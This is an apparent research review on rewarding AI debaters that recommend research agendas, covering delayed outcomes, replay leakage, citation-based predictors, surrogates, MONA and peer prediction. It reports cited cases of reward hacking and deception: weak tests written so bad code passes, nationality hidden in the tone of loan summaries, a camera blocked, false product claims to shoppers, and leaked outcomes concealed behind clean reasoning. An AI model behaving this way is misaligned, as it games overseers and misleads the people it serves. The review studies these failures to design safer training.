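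Experiments on arithmetic support the distinction between the two kinds of error. Earlier analyses had mostly treated grading errors as random and concluded that they only slow training. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that systematically rejecting some correct answers had a similar effect to random errors, but systematically accepting some wrong answers sometimes made training level off too early or made performance collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly reports that the damage depended on the pattern of errors, not their overall rate. A laboratory therefore can't tell from a judge's 65% accuracy whether the judge is safe to train on.

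*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that when feedback is noisy, learning through debate can lose accuracy out of proportion to the noise. If this holds in practice, an outcome with a correlation of 0.09 may be an even worse reward than the tenfold comparison suggests.

### Waiting for live results

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes waiting for real events as the gold standard for testing forecasts, but too slow to be practical. For research directions, the laboratory also has to decide who gets the credit when the result arrives.

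The obvious rule, copied from the rule for verdicts, would teach debaters to lose the argument. If the laboratory funds X, the debater for X gets +1 if X succeeds and −1 if it fails, and the debater for Y gets the opposite. Even when X is the right choice, it fails 90% of the time, so the debater that won the argument gets −0.8 on average. When X is the wrong choice, that debater averages −0.9. The opponent averages +0.8 or +0.9.

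A better rule rewards the winning debater with the result minus the usual success rate. If success counts as 1, failure as 0 and the usual rate is 7.5%, the winner's average reward is +0.025 after a right choice and −0.025 after a wrong one. The debater for Y gets zero because nobody tried Y. This rule works only if the laboratory knows the usual rate. If it wrongly assumes 15%, the winner's average reward is negative even when its agenda was the right choice. If it assumes 2%, the average reward is positive even when the agenda was the wrong choice, so the debater has a reason to win any way it can.

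The judge could also earn credit, for example by stating a probability that X will succeed and later being scored on its accuracy. But its probability depends on what the debaters told it. If neither mentioned that the key instrument didn't exist, the judge may have reasoned well from incomplete information.

The team that does the work deserves more of the credit or blame for the result than any of them. In the earlier example of strong and weak teams, strong teams succeeded with the two agendas 15% and 30% of the time, and weak teams 5% and 10%. If the laboratory matches teams to agendas at random, success has a correlation of 0.21 with having a strong team and 0.14 with having picked the better agenda. By squared correlation, the result is more than twice as informative about the team as about the choice. The laboratory can correct for some of the team's effect by comparing each result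 with the team's own record, if it has one.

Working out which arguments deserve credit is even harder. Kenton and colleagues could compare several versions of the same critique because the judge voted on each one. A laboratory can't compare arguments by their research outcomes in this way, because it would have to fund the same research direction once for each version of the argument.

By the time the research outcome is known, the laboratory will have replaced the debater with a newer model. Training the old model further would be pointless, and training the new one on the old debate works badly. Common reinforcement learning algorithms weight a recorded response by its probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the new model is 1% less likely to choose each word of a 1,000-word argument, the weight is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004,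 so the old debate has almost no effect on the new model.

The laboratory can still keep the proposal, the verdict and the result. It can use them later to test a new model on the same decision or to train a model that predicts outcomes.

### Replaying past decisions

In a replay, the laboratory picks a past date, gives the debaters and the judge only what people could have read by then, and asks them to choose between agendas that were open at the time. The laboratory already knows what happened, so it can give the reward within minutes. It can also replace the model without difficulty, because the new one can replay every decision from the start. If different groups pursued the competing agendas, the laboratory has outcomes for both, but agendas abandoned without a record will be missing.

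A debater's reward has to depend on the verdict as well as on the historical outcome, because the debaters' arguments can't change what happened. If the laboratory assigns one debater to argue for X and rewards it whenever X did better historically, the debater earns the same reward for a brilliant argument as for a terrible one, so training can't improve its arguments.

The laboratory could use history to train only the judge, rewarding it for picking the agenda that did better, and then reward the debaters according to its verdicts. Or it could reward both debaters whenever the judge picks the better agenda. A debater assigned to the worse agenda would then do best by helping the judge see that agenda's weaknesses. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* suggests that this kind of cooperative training is promising and underexplored. But cooperating debaters have less reason to search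 for each other's mistakes, and when one model plays both, they probably make many of the same ones.

The original team has nothing to gain or lose from a replay, but its skill and its funders' support still affect the outcome.

Existing replays test models but don't train debaters. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 tasks from four areas of AI research, including language-model agents and image generation. In a quarter of the tasks, the model ranks research options for a hypothetical team, using only papers from before a cutoff date. The benchmark compares this ranking with one based largely on how the field later developed. Systems that searched the earlier papers gave answers that were easier to trace to evidence, but their answers matched later developments only modestly better than those of plain language models, and not on every type of task. These systems often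 made wrong predictions even when they cited relevant papers.

Most of these tasks have a six-month horizon, and some have only three. This keeps the results recent, but it rewards predicting which work will soon gain momentum rather than which work will turn out to matter.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had models propose ideas from earlier literature, matched the ideas to papers published over the following 30 months, and scored each idea by the matched papers' citations and acceptance at good venues. A language-model judge's ratings of two idea generators did not differ significantly, but the generator that could search the literature scored 2.5 times higher on later impact. Ideas the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower later impact (correlation −0.29).

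Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. If so, training debaters on a language model's verdicts would teach them to sound novel, and a replay would expose the problem. But a novel idea may also score badly in a replay because nobody tried it, so no later paper matches it. Each explanation is probably true of some low-scoring ideas.

A model trained on matching could score higher by being vague, because a vague idea resembles more papers than a precise one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested models on 624 replays across 52 topics. The open model Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and the researchers couldn't tell how much the breadth had raised its score.

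### When the model already knows what happened

A replay works only if the model doesn't know the result. Leakage is the use of knowledge from after the cutoff date. A model can pick up this knowledge in training even if the laboratory hides every later document.

Suppose a debater remembers how 30% of the replayed decisions turned out and picks the better agenda in 60% of the rest. Its accuracy is 72% in the replay but 60% on new decisions. This gap makes a test score misleading, and it does more harm in training, where recalling the answer earns more reward than weighing the evidence. The debater could learn to recall which agenda won and then write an argument that seems to rely only on older evidence. If the judge also remembers the outcome, it may vote for the historical winner whatever the debaters say.

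Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't reliably stop it from using that knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments. Some had answers that were known before any model's training data ended, and others had answers that came only after all the models' training data ended. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance between them.

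The later questions might simply have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on questions that resolved in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, had an average squared error of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, had an error of 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, the two models did about equally well.

Famous results may be the hardest to hide from a model. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, which get far more coverage. By the same logic, a model would more easily ignore the outcome of an obscure enzyme project than the success of neural networks, though nobody tested this on research agendas.

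*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) checks for leakage by having a judge search the web for later terms, methods or discoveries in a model's answer, and gives contaminated answers no credit. This catches obvious leaks, but Li, Wang and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can show no leakage while its forecast still benefits from what it remembers. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning wrote the cleanest reasoning and had the largest remaining gaps. ForeSci's check has a similar limit, since Tian and colleagues looked for explicit mentions of later developments. But its cutoffs are late in 2025, so a model whose training data ended earlier can't have seen the answers.

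The more reliable remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before a fixed date, and such models exist. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) compares them with modern models on communications from the US Federal Reserve, and finds that the modern models have memorized outcomes too recent to be in the date-limited models' training data. It also finds that in one open model's training data, the text from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee ended a year before the cutoff its developers had stated, which is a reason to distrust published cutoff dates.

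The long delay before research outcomes are known also causes a problem when debaters are trained on past agendas. To replay an eight-year agenda that finished in 2026, the laboratory needs debaters trained only on text written by the end of 2018. These debaters would have much less text to learn from, and none of it would cover the methods that the laboratory is choosing between now.

### Training a predictor of outcomes

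The third design trains a reward model on old results, and the model can then score new proposals such as X and Y before anyone funds either. It can keep scoring proposals when a new debater replaces the old one. But like the judge, it is a model, so its errors are partly systematic, and a debater can learn to exploit them. It also goes out of date as fields change.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a predictor on citations. They collected 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs from the same field and period in which one paper had clearly more citations. The model read the title and abstract of each paper in a pair and received a reward of 1 if it picked the one with more citations. Training improved their most accurate model from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs. They counted an answer as correct only if the model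 gave it with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

Tong and colleagues checked for leakage more carefully than most. On papers from 2025, the same model scored 83.1%. On papers that came out after the underlying model's release, which it can't have read about in its original training, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. The predictor also improved on pairs of papers by the same computer scientist from the same quarter, where it couldn't simply recognise a strong team.

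Given these checks, the predictor probably learned something real about citations, but its task differs from choosing a research direction. The abstracts describe finished work, often including its results, which nobody has when choosing an agenda. The 2025 papers had gathered citations for less than 19 months. The labels compare papers only within a field, so they aren't direct evidence about whether to fund one field over another.

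Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the predictor to train a model that proposes ideas. For each starting paper, the model wrote eight ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat according to the predictor. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. With a reward model that lacked the citation training, the figure was still 73.0%, so nearly three quarters of the gain over an even split didn't require outcome data.

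The three evaluating models correctly predicted citations for 84.4% of pairs of real papers, which is some reason to trust them. But they may share the reward model's weaknesses, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) made the task more like choosing a direction in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. They extracted the goal and idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. Their predictor then predicted which of five citations-per-year classes each idea fell into. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one class 90.6% of the time. They trained the predictor and the idea generator on separate papers to reduce the chance of the generator exploiting something the predictor had memorised.

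By majority vote of three language models, the share of generated ideas that were impactful compared with a real paper's idea rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. The evaluators disagreed considerably:

| Evaluator | Judged impactful before training | Judged impactful after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 51.7% |

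All three preferred the trained model, which is evidence that its ideas changed in a way language models favor. The 51.7% is not a hit rate, because no later event confirmed any of these judgments. One of the trained model's sample ideas also includes a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" for a system that nobody had built, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a strength.

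Kale and colleagues balanced their training and test papers by year and citation class, so both sets came from the same years. The predictor could therefore learn which topics became popular in 2018, for example, and apply that to test papers from the same year. Someone choosing a research agenda in 2018 would not have that information, so Tong and colleagues' test on later papers is more convincing.

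The reward is also the same for all very successful papers. The five classes receive 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5, so a paper with 4,000 citations a year gets the same 5 as one with 40. A small chance of an enormous success would therefore add little to an agenda's expected reward.

Benchmark results are a more objective label. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas that researchers had tested on the same public benchmark, and trained a model to predict which had scored higher. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, again counting only answers that held when the ideas were shown in either order. This label compares measured results for both ideas and doesn't depend on their popularity. But a higher score may come from a team's engineering rather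 than its idea, and predicting scores is a much narrower task than judging whether an agenda was worth eight years.

On papers from 2024 onwards in other areas of AI, the same model was right only 45.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-5. The change of subject and the later dates may both have contributed to the low accuracy. On a test set that other researchers built, a reasoning version of the model reached 67.5%, so some of the skill carries over.

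Even with objective labels, training produced reward hacking. One version stopped writing out its reasoning before answering. Another justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a predictor on each researcher's present opinion of 2,000 ideas, not on outcomes, so its reward is a form of foresight approval. Its safeguards would also suit an outcome predictor. A separate model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the predictor scores it, and an idea loses reward if it presents expected results as established. Two PhD students each compared their own trained model's ideas with GPT-4.1's, and preferred their own model's in 19 and 17 of 30 cases. The human judgments are an advantage over the other experiments, but 36 out of 60 could easily be luck.

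To train debaters with any of these predictors, a laboratory would still have to make the reward depend on the arguments. If the predictor reads only the two proposals, its score doesn't change with what the debaters say, but if it also reads the debate, it acts as another judge and the debaters are rewarded for persuading it.

### Uptake and counterfactual impact

Citations measure how much other researchers used or at least mentioned a paper. Counterfactual impact depends on what they would have used instead. If a paper receives 400 citations, but a rival would have published the same result two months later, most of those citations would have gone to the rival without the first paper.

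A debater trained on citations would therefore favour crowded problems. In the earlier example of rival discoverers, choosing the less crowded agenda Y gained more than choosing X, although X's yearly benefit was twice as large. If citations are proportional to yearly benefit, a reward trained on citations would score X twice as high as Y.

Some citations also come from a laboratory's fame, which attracts readers whatever a paper's merit. Tong and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and showed that reputation doesn't fully explain their predictor's performance. They note, however, that such controls can't remove every bias from citations and that early citations miss papers that become influential late.

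A developer could try to correct the labels by checking how soon a similar paper appeared and giving less credit when the gap was short. This would lower the reward for winning a close race. It would work less well for discoveries with no near-duplicate, because rival researchers may have stopped when the first paper came out, and their unfinished work doesn't appear in the citation data.

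## Signals available between the verdict and the outcome

While a laboratory waits for an agenda's outcome, it could use citations, an overseer's opinion of each step, early results that predict later ones, ratings that evaluators give after seeing a simulated future, or forecasters' skill at predicting one another's forecasts.

### Approval in place of results

A debate's verdict gives a kind of reward called foresight approval, which is only as good as the overseer's forecasts of long-run value. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that foresight approval still removes the incentive for some kinds of reward hacking.

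In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step of a long task gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) gives each step only its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without looking at what the step led to.

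Suppose an AI system recommends a research agenda and later writes the report used to judge whether the agenda succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach the system to recommend agendas whose results are easy to present as successes. MONA removes this incentive by rewarding the recommendation based only on the overseer's approval when it is made.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a bad program passed. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

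In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

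The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned several steps ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced a language model's opinion of each loan summary with a different source of approval. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the summary and used the result as the approval. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model's decisions responded to that tone. Approval that depends on simulated outcomes can therefore bring back the hacking that independent approval prevents.

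They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid accordingly, so the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. Similarly, a laboratory that used a market to predict whether evaluators will call agenda X a success would reward agendas that are easy to oversell.

MONA needs an overseer who can tell in advance which steps are useful. The overseer need not be very accurate, and noisy approval still worked in the grid environment when the agent could plan a few steps ahead. But MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a debater misleading the judge about X within one debate. It can also rule out good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a Go move by AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer in 1990 might have disapproved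 of neural networks for much the same reason.

### Early results that predict late ones

Cancer researchers often measure whether a treatment shrinks tumours because they would have to wait years to see whether it prolongs life. Statisticians call an early measure of this kind a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction of the late outcome, in three steps:

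1. Take an older dataset that records both the early indicators and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the indicators.
2. Use the model to predict the late outcome of each person in a new experiment, where only the early indicators are known.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for people who didn't.

If the experiment assigned the treatment fairly, this gives the true long-run effect under two further conditions. The first, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the indicators, so once you know someone's indicators, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help you predict their outcome. The second, comparability, is that the indicators predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. You can't confirm either condition from the data, because neither dataset contains both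 the treatment and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment that followed people at four California sites for nine years. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment predicts later employment. Riverside's first six quarters of data then gave a close estimate of the programme's nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the real outcomes, because the predictions leave out much of the luck that affects people later.

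This would be very useful for research decisions, where luck dominates the outcomes. Suppose a good chooser's agendas reach a two-year milestone 40% of the time and an ordinary chooser's 20% of the time. A quarter of the agendas that reach it go on to succeed, and none of the others do. The hit rates are still 10% and 5%, but we can now use the milestone to tell the choosers apart after about 78 decisions each, instead of 430, and each result arrives six years earlier.

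The advantage can disappear once debaters earn reward for milestones. Suppose they learn to recommend agendas with easy milestones, so that 60% of the agendas reach one but only 5% of those succeed. The index would predict a hit rate of 15%, but the true rate would be 3%. Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. Clicks on informative adverts predict sales, but a clickbait advert can attract many clicks without selling anything. They suggest using several indicators, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website, because one advert is less likely to inflate them all.

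*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

Such reversals seem to be rare online. Experts from 15 platforms broadly agreed on this at a workshop. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) finds that in 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It concludes that the gain from running more, shorter tests outweighs the lost reliability.

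A research laboratory has less reason for confidence in surrogates. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, yet Sigerson and colleagues report that so few last long enough that checks on surrogates often have little power to detect errors. The experts also said that the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the outcome itself, can do poorly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. New research agendas usually resemble these cases more than they resemble a small change to a website.

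Surrogacy can fail because an agenda also trains people and produces tools that no milestone records. Even when the milestones carry the whole effect, it can fail if something unobserved influences both the milestone and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-run effects. For example, strong teams tend both to reach milestones and to succeed later. If a laboratory lends a weak team engineers for a year to help it reach the milestone, the surrogate index will predict as much later success for that team as for a strong one.

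### Many small signals instead of one rare outcome

An early indicator can also serve as a training reward. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tried this on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. They wanted more users to return on later days, but a single reply has little effect on whether a user does. They trained a model to predict 39 signals of users' later behaviour, such as whether a user gains an insight, complains or returns. They then used a weighted sum of these predictions to pick the best of several possible replies.

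In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return alone raised a separate estimate of retention by 0.78 percentage points, while using a combination of 26 signals raised it by 1.54 points. The predicted chance of return hardly differed between replies, so it was little help in choosing among them. An eight-year outcome would probably distinguish even less between two arguments in a debate.

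Zhu and colleagues trained a chatbot on a combination of signals, including how likely the user was to agree with a reply, and gave it to about 6,700 users for three weeks. Seven-day retention was 2.6 points higher than in a similar group using the old version. Choosing replies only for likely agreement raised estimated retention by 1.47 points, almost as much as the combination's estimated gain, but users then wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. A developer who looked only at retention would have seen little difference between a balanced chatbot and a flattering one.

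A laboratory could reward debaters for similar small signals, such as whether a pilot study replicates or whether critics' objections lead the team to change its plan, but it would still have to decide how much each signal counts. Zhu and colleagues chose their weights by hand. When they instead based 17 weights on how closely the signals were linked to users returning, the result was slightly worse than rewarding agreement alone. A laboratory that makes five decisions a year couldn't measure the links between signals and research success well, so its weights would mostly reflect somebody's opinion about what makes research succeed.

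More intensive training on the same reward also lengthened the average reply from 116 words to 253 without adding much content. A reward that works for choosing among existing proposals may therefore be unsafe for training a debater to write new ones.

### Ratings after a simulated future

People often rate advice before they see its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers, who couldn't see all the product details. When training rewarded the chatbot for immediate satisfaction, it learned to make false claims, for example that a television had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted. Satisfaction rose while shoppers made worse purchases.

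In the alternative proposed by Liang and colleagues, a simulator shows the evaluator what happens after the purchase, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. The evaluator then rates the advice. The simulator doesn't read the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the simulator's predictions too optimistic. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says.

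They then had 200 people use one chatbot trained each way:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they saw what they had bought.

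Unlike real outcomes, a simulation can show a future for research agenda Y as well as for X. The shopping simulator could look up in a table whether the television was 8K, but no such table exists for agendas. The simulator therefore has to forecast whether X will work, and it may make the same mistakes as the judge. If debaters can choose which agendas to propose, they will learn to propose the ones that the simulator overrates, even though they can't influence it with words. Most research agendas are also long processes with many stages, which Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture.

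Showing the evaluator a single future also invites outcome bias. If the simulator correctly gives X a 10% chance of success, the evaluator will see X fail nine times in ten and may mark down a good choice. Showing a hundred simulated futures, about ten of them successes, would avoid this, but the evaluator would learn little more from them than from the simulator's 10% estimate.

Farquhar and colleagues consider foresight approval safer than hindsight for AI systems much more capable than people, mainly because of their loan experiment. Hindsight removes the reward for false promises, as long as the simulator can tell that they are false, while foresight approval removes the reward for manipulating later steps. A system that only argues for X has few later steps to manipulate, so hindsight better addresses its main incentive, which is to make false promises. The loan experiment is a serious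 warning about using hindsight for a system that also runs the agenda and reports on it.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

When a question will have no answer for decades, or ever, an organiser can still score each person's answer against other people's, which researchers call peer prediction. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested one version, reciprocal scoring, in two studies (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate teams, asks each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast, and gives larger prizes for closer predictions.

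A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully does best by researching it too, because both teams are trying to find the truth. In the first study, Karger and colleagues used questions with known answers and randomly assigned people to different scoring rules. People who were scored on how well they predicted the other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people scored against the real answers, and both groups were more accurate than a group that wasn't scored on accuracy.

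The second study asked very accurate forecasters how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 if the government adopted each policy immediately and nothing else changed. If Karger and colleagues had only asked for expected deaths with and without a mask mandate, forecasters might have given a higher figure with the mandate, because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying. Questions about research can have the same problem. The answer to "How likely is X to succeed if the laboratory funds it?" partly reflects that laboratories fund agendas that already look promising. Asking how likely X would be to succeed "if the laboratory funded it tomorrow" comes closer to measuring the effect of the choice.

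Karger and colleagues say that the resulting ranking of policies held up in hindsight, but nobody could score it against a known answer, so the first study is better evidence of accuracy. It shows that the method can work when forecasters are independent and make an effort, but the score itself doesn't guarantee either condition. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. If all three said zero without doing any work, each would win the full prize. If the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard, the others do best by working hard too.

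The method can also penalize a forecaster for knowing more than the others. Suppose she finds evidence that agenda Y has a 30% chance of success, but expects the other team to say 5%. She will score better by saying 5%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the whole team has a 0.5% chance of missing it.

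That calculation fails for AI judges if they are copies of one model, because a fact missing from one copy is probably missing from all 50. Two teams of copies could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong about Y. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, but they are trained on much of the same text. The score would then reward a judge for sharing the field's bias against Y, and debaters trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to exploit that bias.

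### Correcting the judge with late outcomes

A laboratory could combine fast verdicts with slow outcomes. The debaters for agendas X and Y earn their rewards from the judge's verdict that day, without waiting for the outcome. The judge also estimates the probability that each agenda will succeed by a fixed standard. The laboratory stores the debate and funds the winning agenda. When the result arrives eight years later, the laboratory uses it to retrain the judge, which then trains the next generation of debaters. A new judge can learn from old debates, which new debaters can't easily do.

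Suppose the judge makes the following estimates, and the laboratory always funds the agendas with the highest ones:

| Kind of agenda | Judge's estimate | True hit rate | Judge's estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles a famous success | 30% | 5% | About 5% |
| Extends existing work | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Uses an unfamiliar method | 3% | 20% | 3% |

The laboratory starts by funding only agendas that resemble famous successes. It has about an 81% chance of seeing two or fewer successes in its first 30 results. If the judge's estimate of 30% were right, that chance would be only 0.2%, so a laboratory that sees so few can be confident that the judge is wrong. It then lowers the estimate, turns to agendas that extend existing work and raises its hit rate from 5% to 12%.

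Detecting a large error about a common kind of agenda takes far fewer outcomes than telling a chooser with a 10% success rate from one with a 5% rate. But making 30 decisions still takes six years, and the last result arrives eight years after that. With an afternoon of training, debaters can find a new way to mislead the judge, so late outcomes can only correct flaws that persist for many years.

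The laboratory never corrects the error about unfamiliar methods because it doesn't fund them. If Y uses such a method, it will keep losing to X or to whatever replaces X. To find the error, the laboratory would have to fund some agendas against the judge's advice. If it gave one of its five yearly choices to an unfamiliar method for ten years, it would have a 62% chance of seeing at least two successes. If the judge's estimate of 3% were right, that chance would be only about 3%.

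The laboratory could correct the judge sooner by retraining it on two-year milestones, and use the eight-year outcomes to check that the milestones still predict success. Debaters would never earn a reward directly for a milestone, but they would learn that the judge favors agendas likely to reach milestones. If this led them to propose agendas with easy milestones, the laboratory would find out six years after the milestones became misleading.

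The correction must also keep the debaters from influencing what the judge learns. If the AI system that recommended X also writes the evaluation of X, any exaggeration of X's success will teach the next judge to approve similar recommendations. MONA is meant to prevent this kind of multi-step hacking. The laboratory can reduce the risk by setting the evaluation standard before the debate and having people who had no part in the agenda apply it.

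The judge can't learn from results, even honestly reported ones, to separate a research agenda's merit from the support it received, or to discount a success that a rival would have produced a year later.
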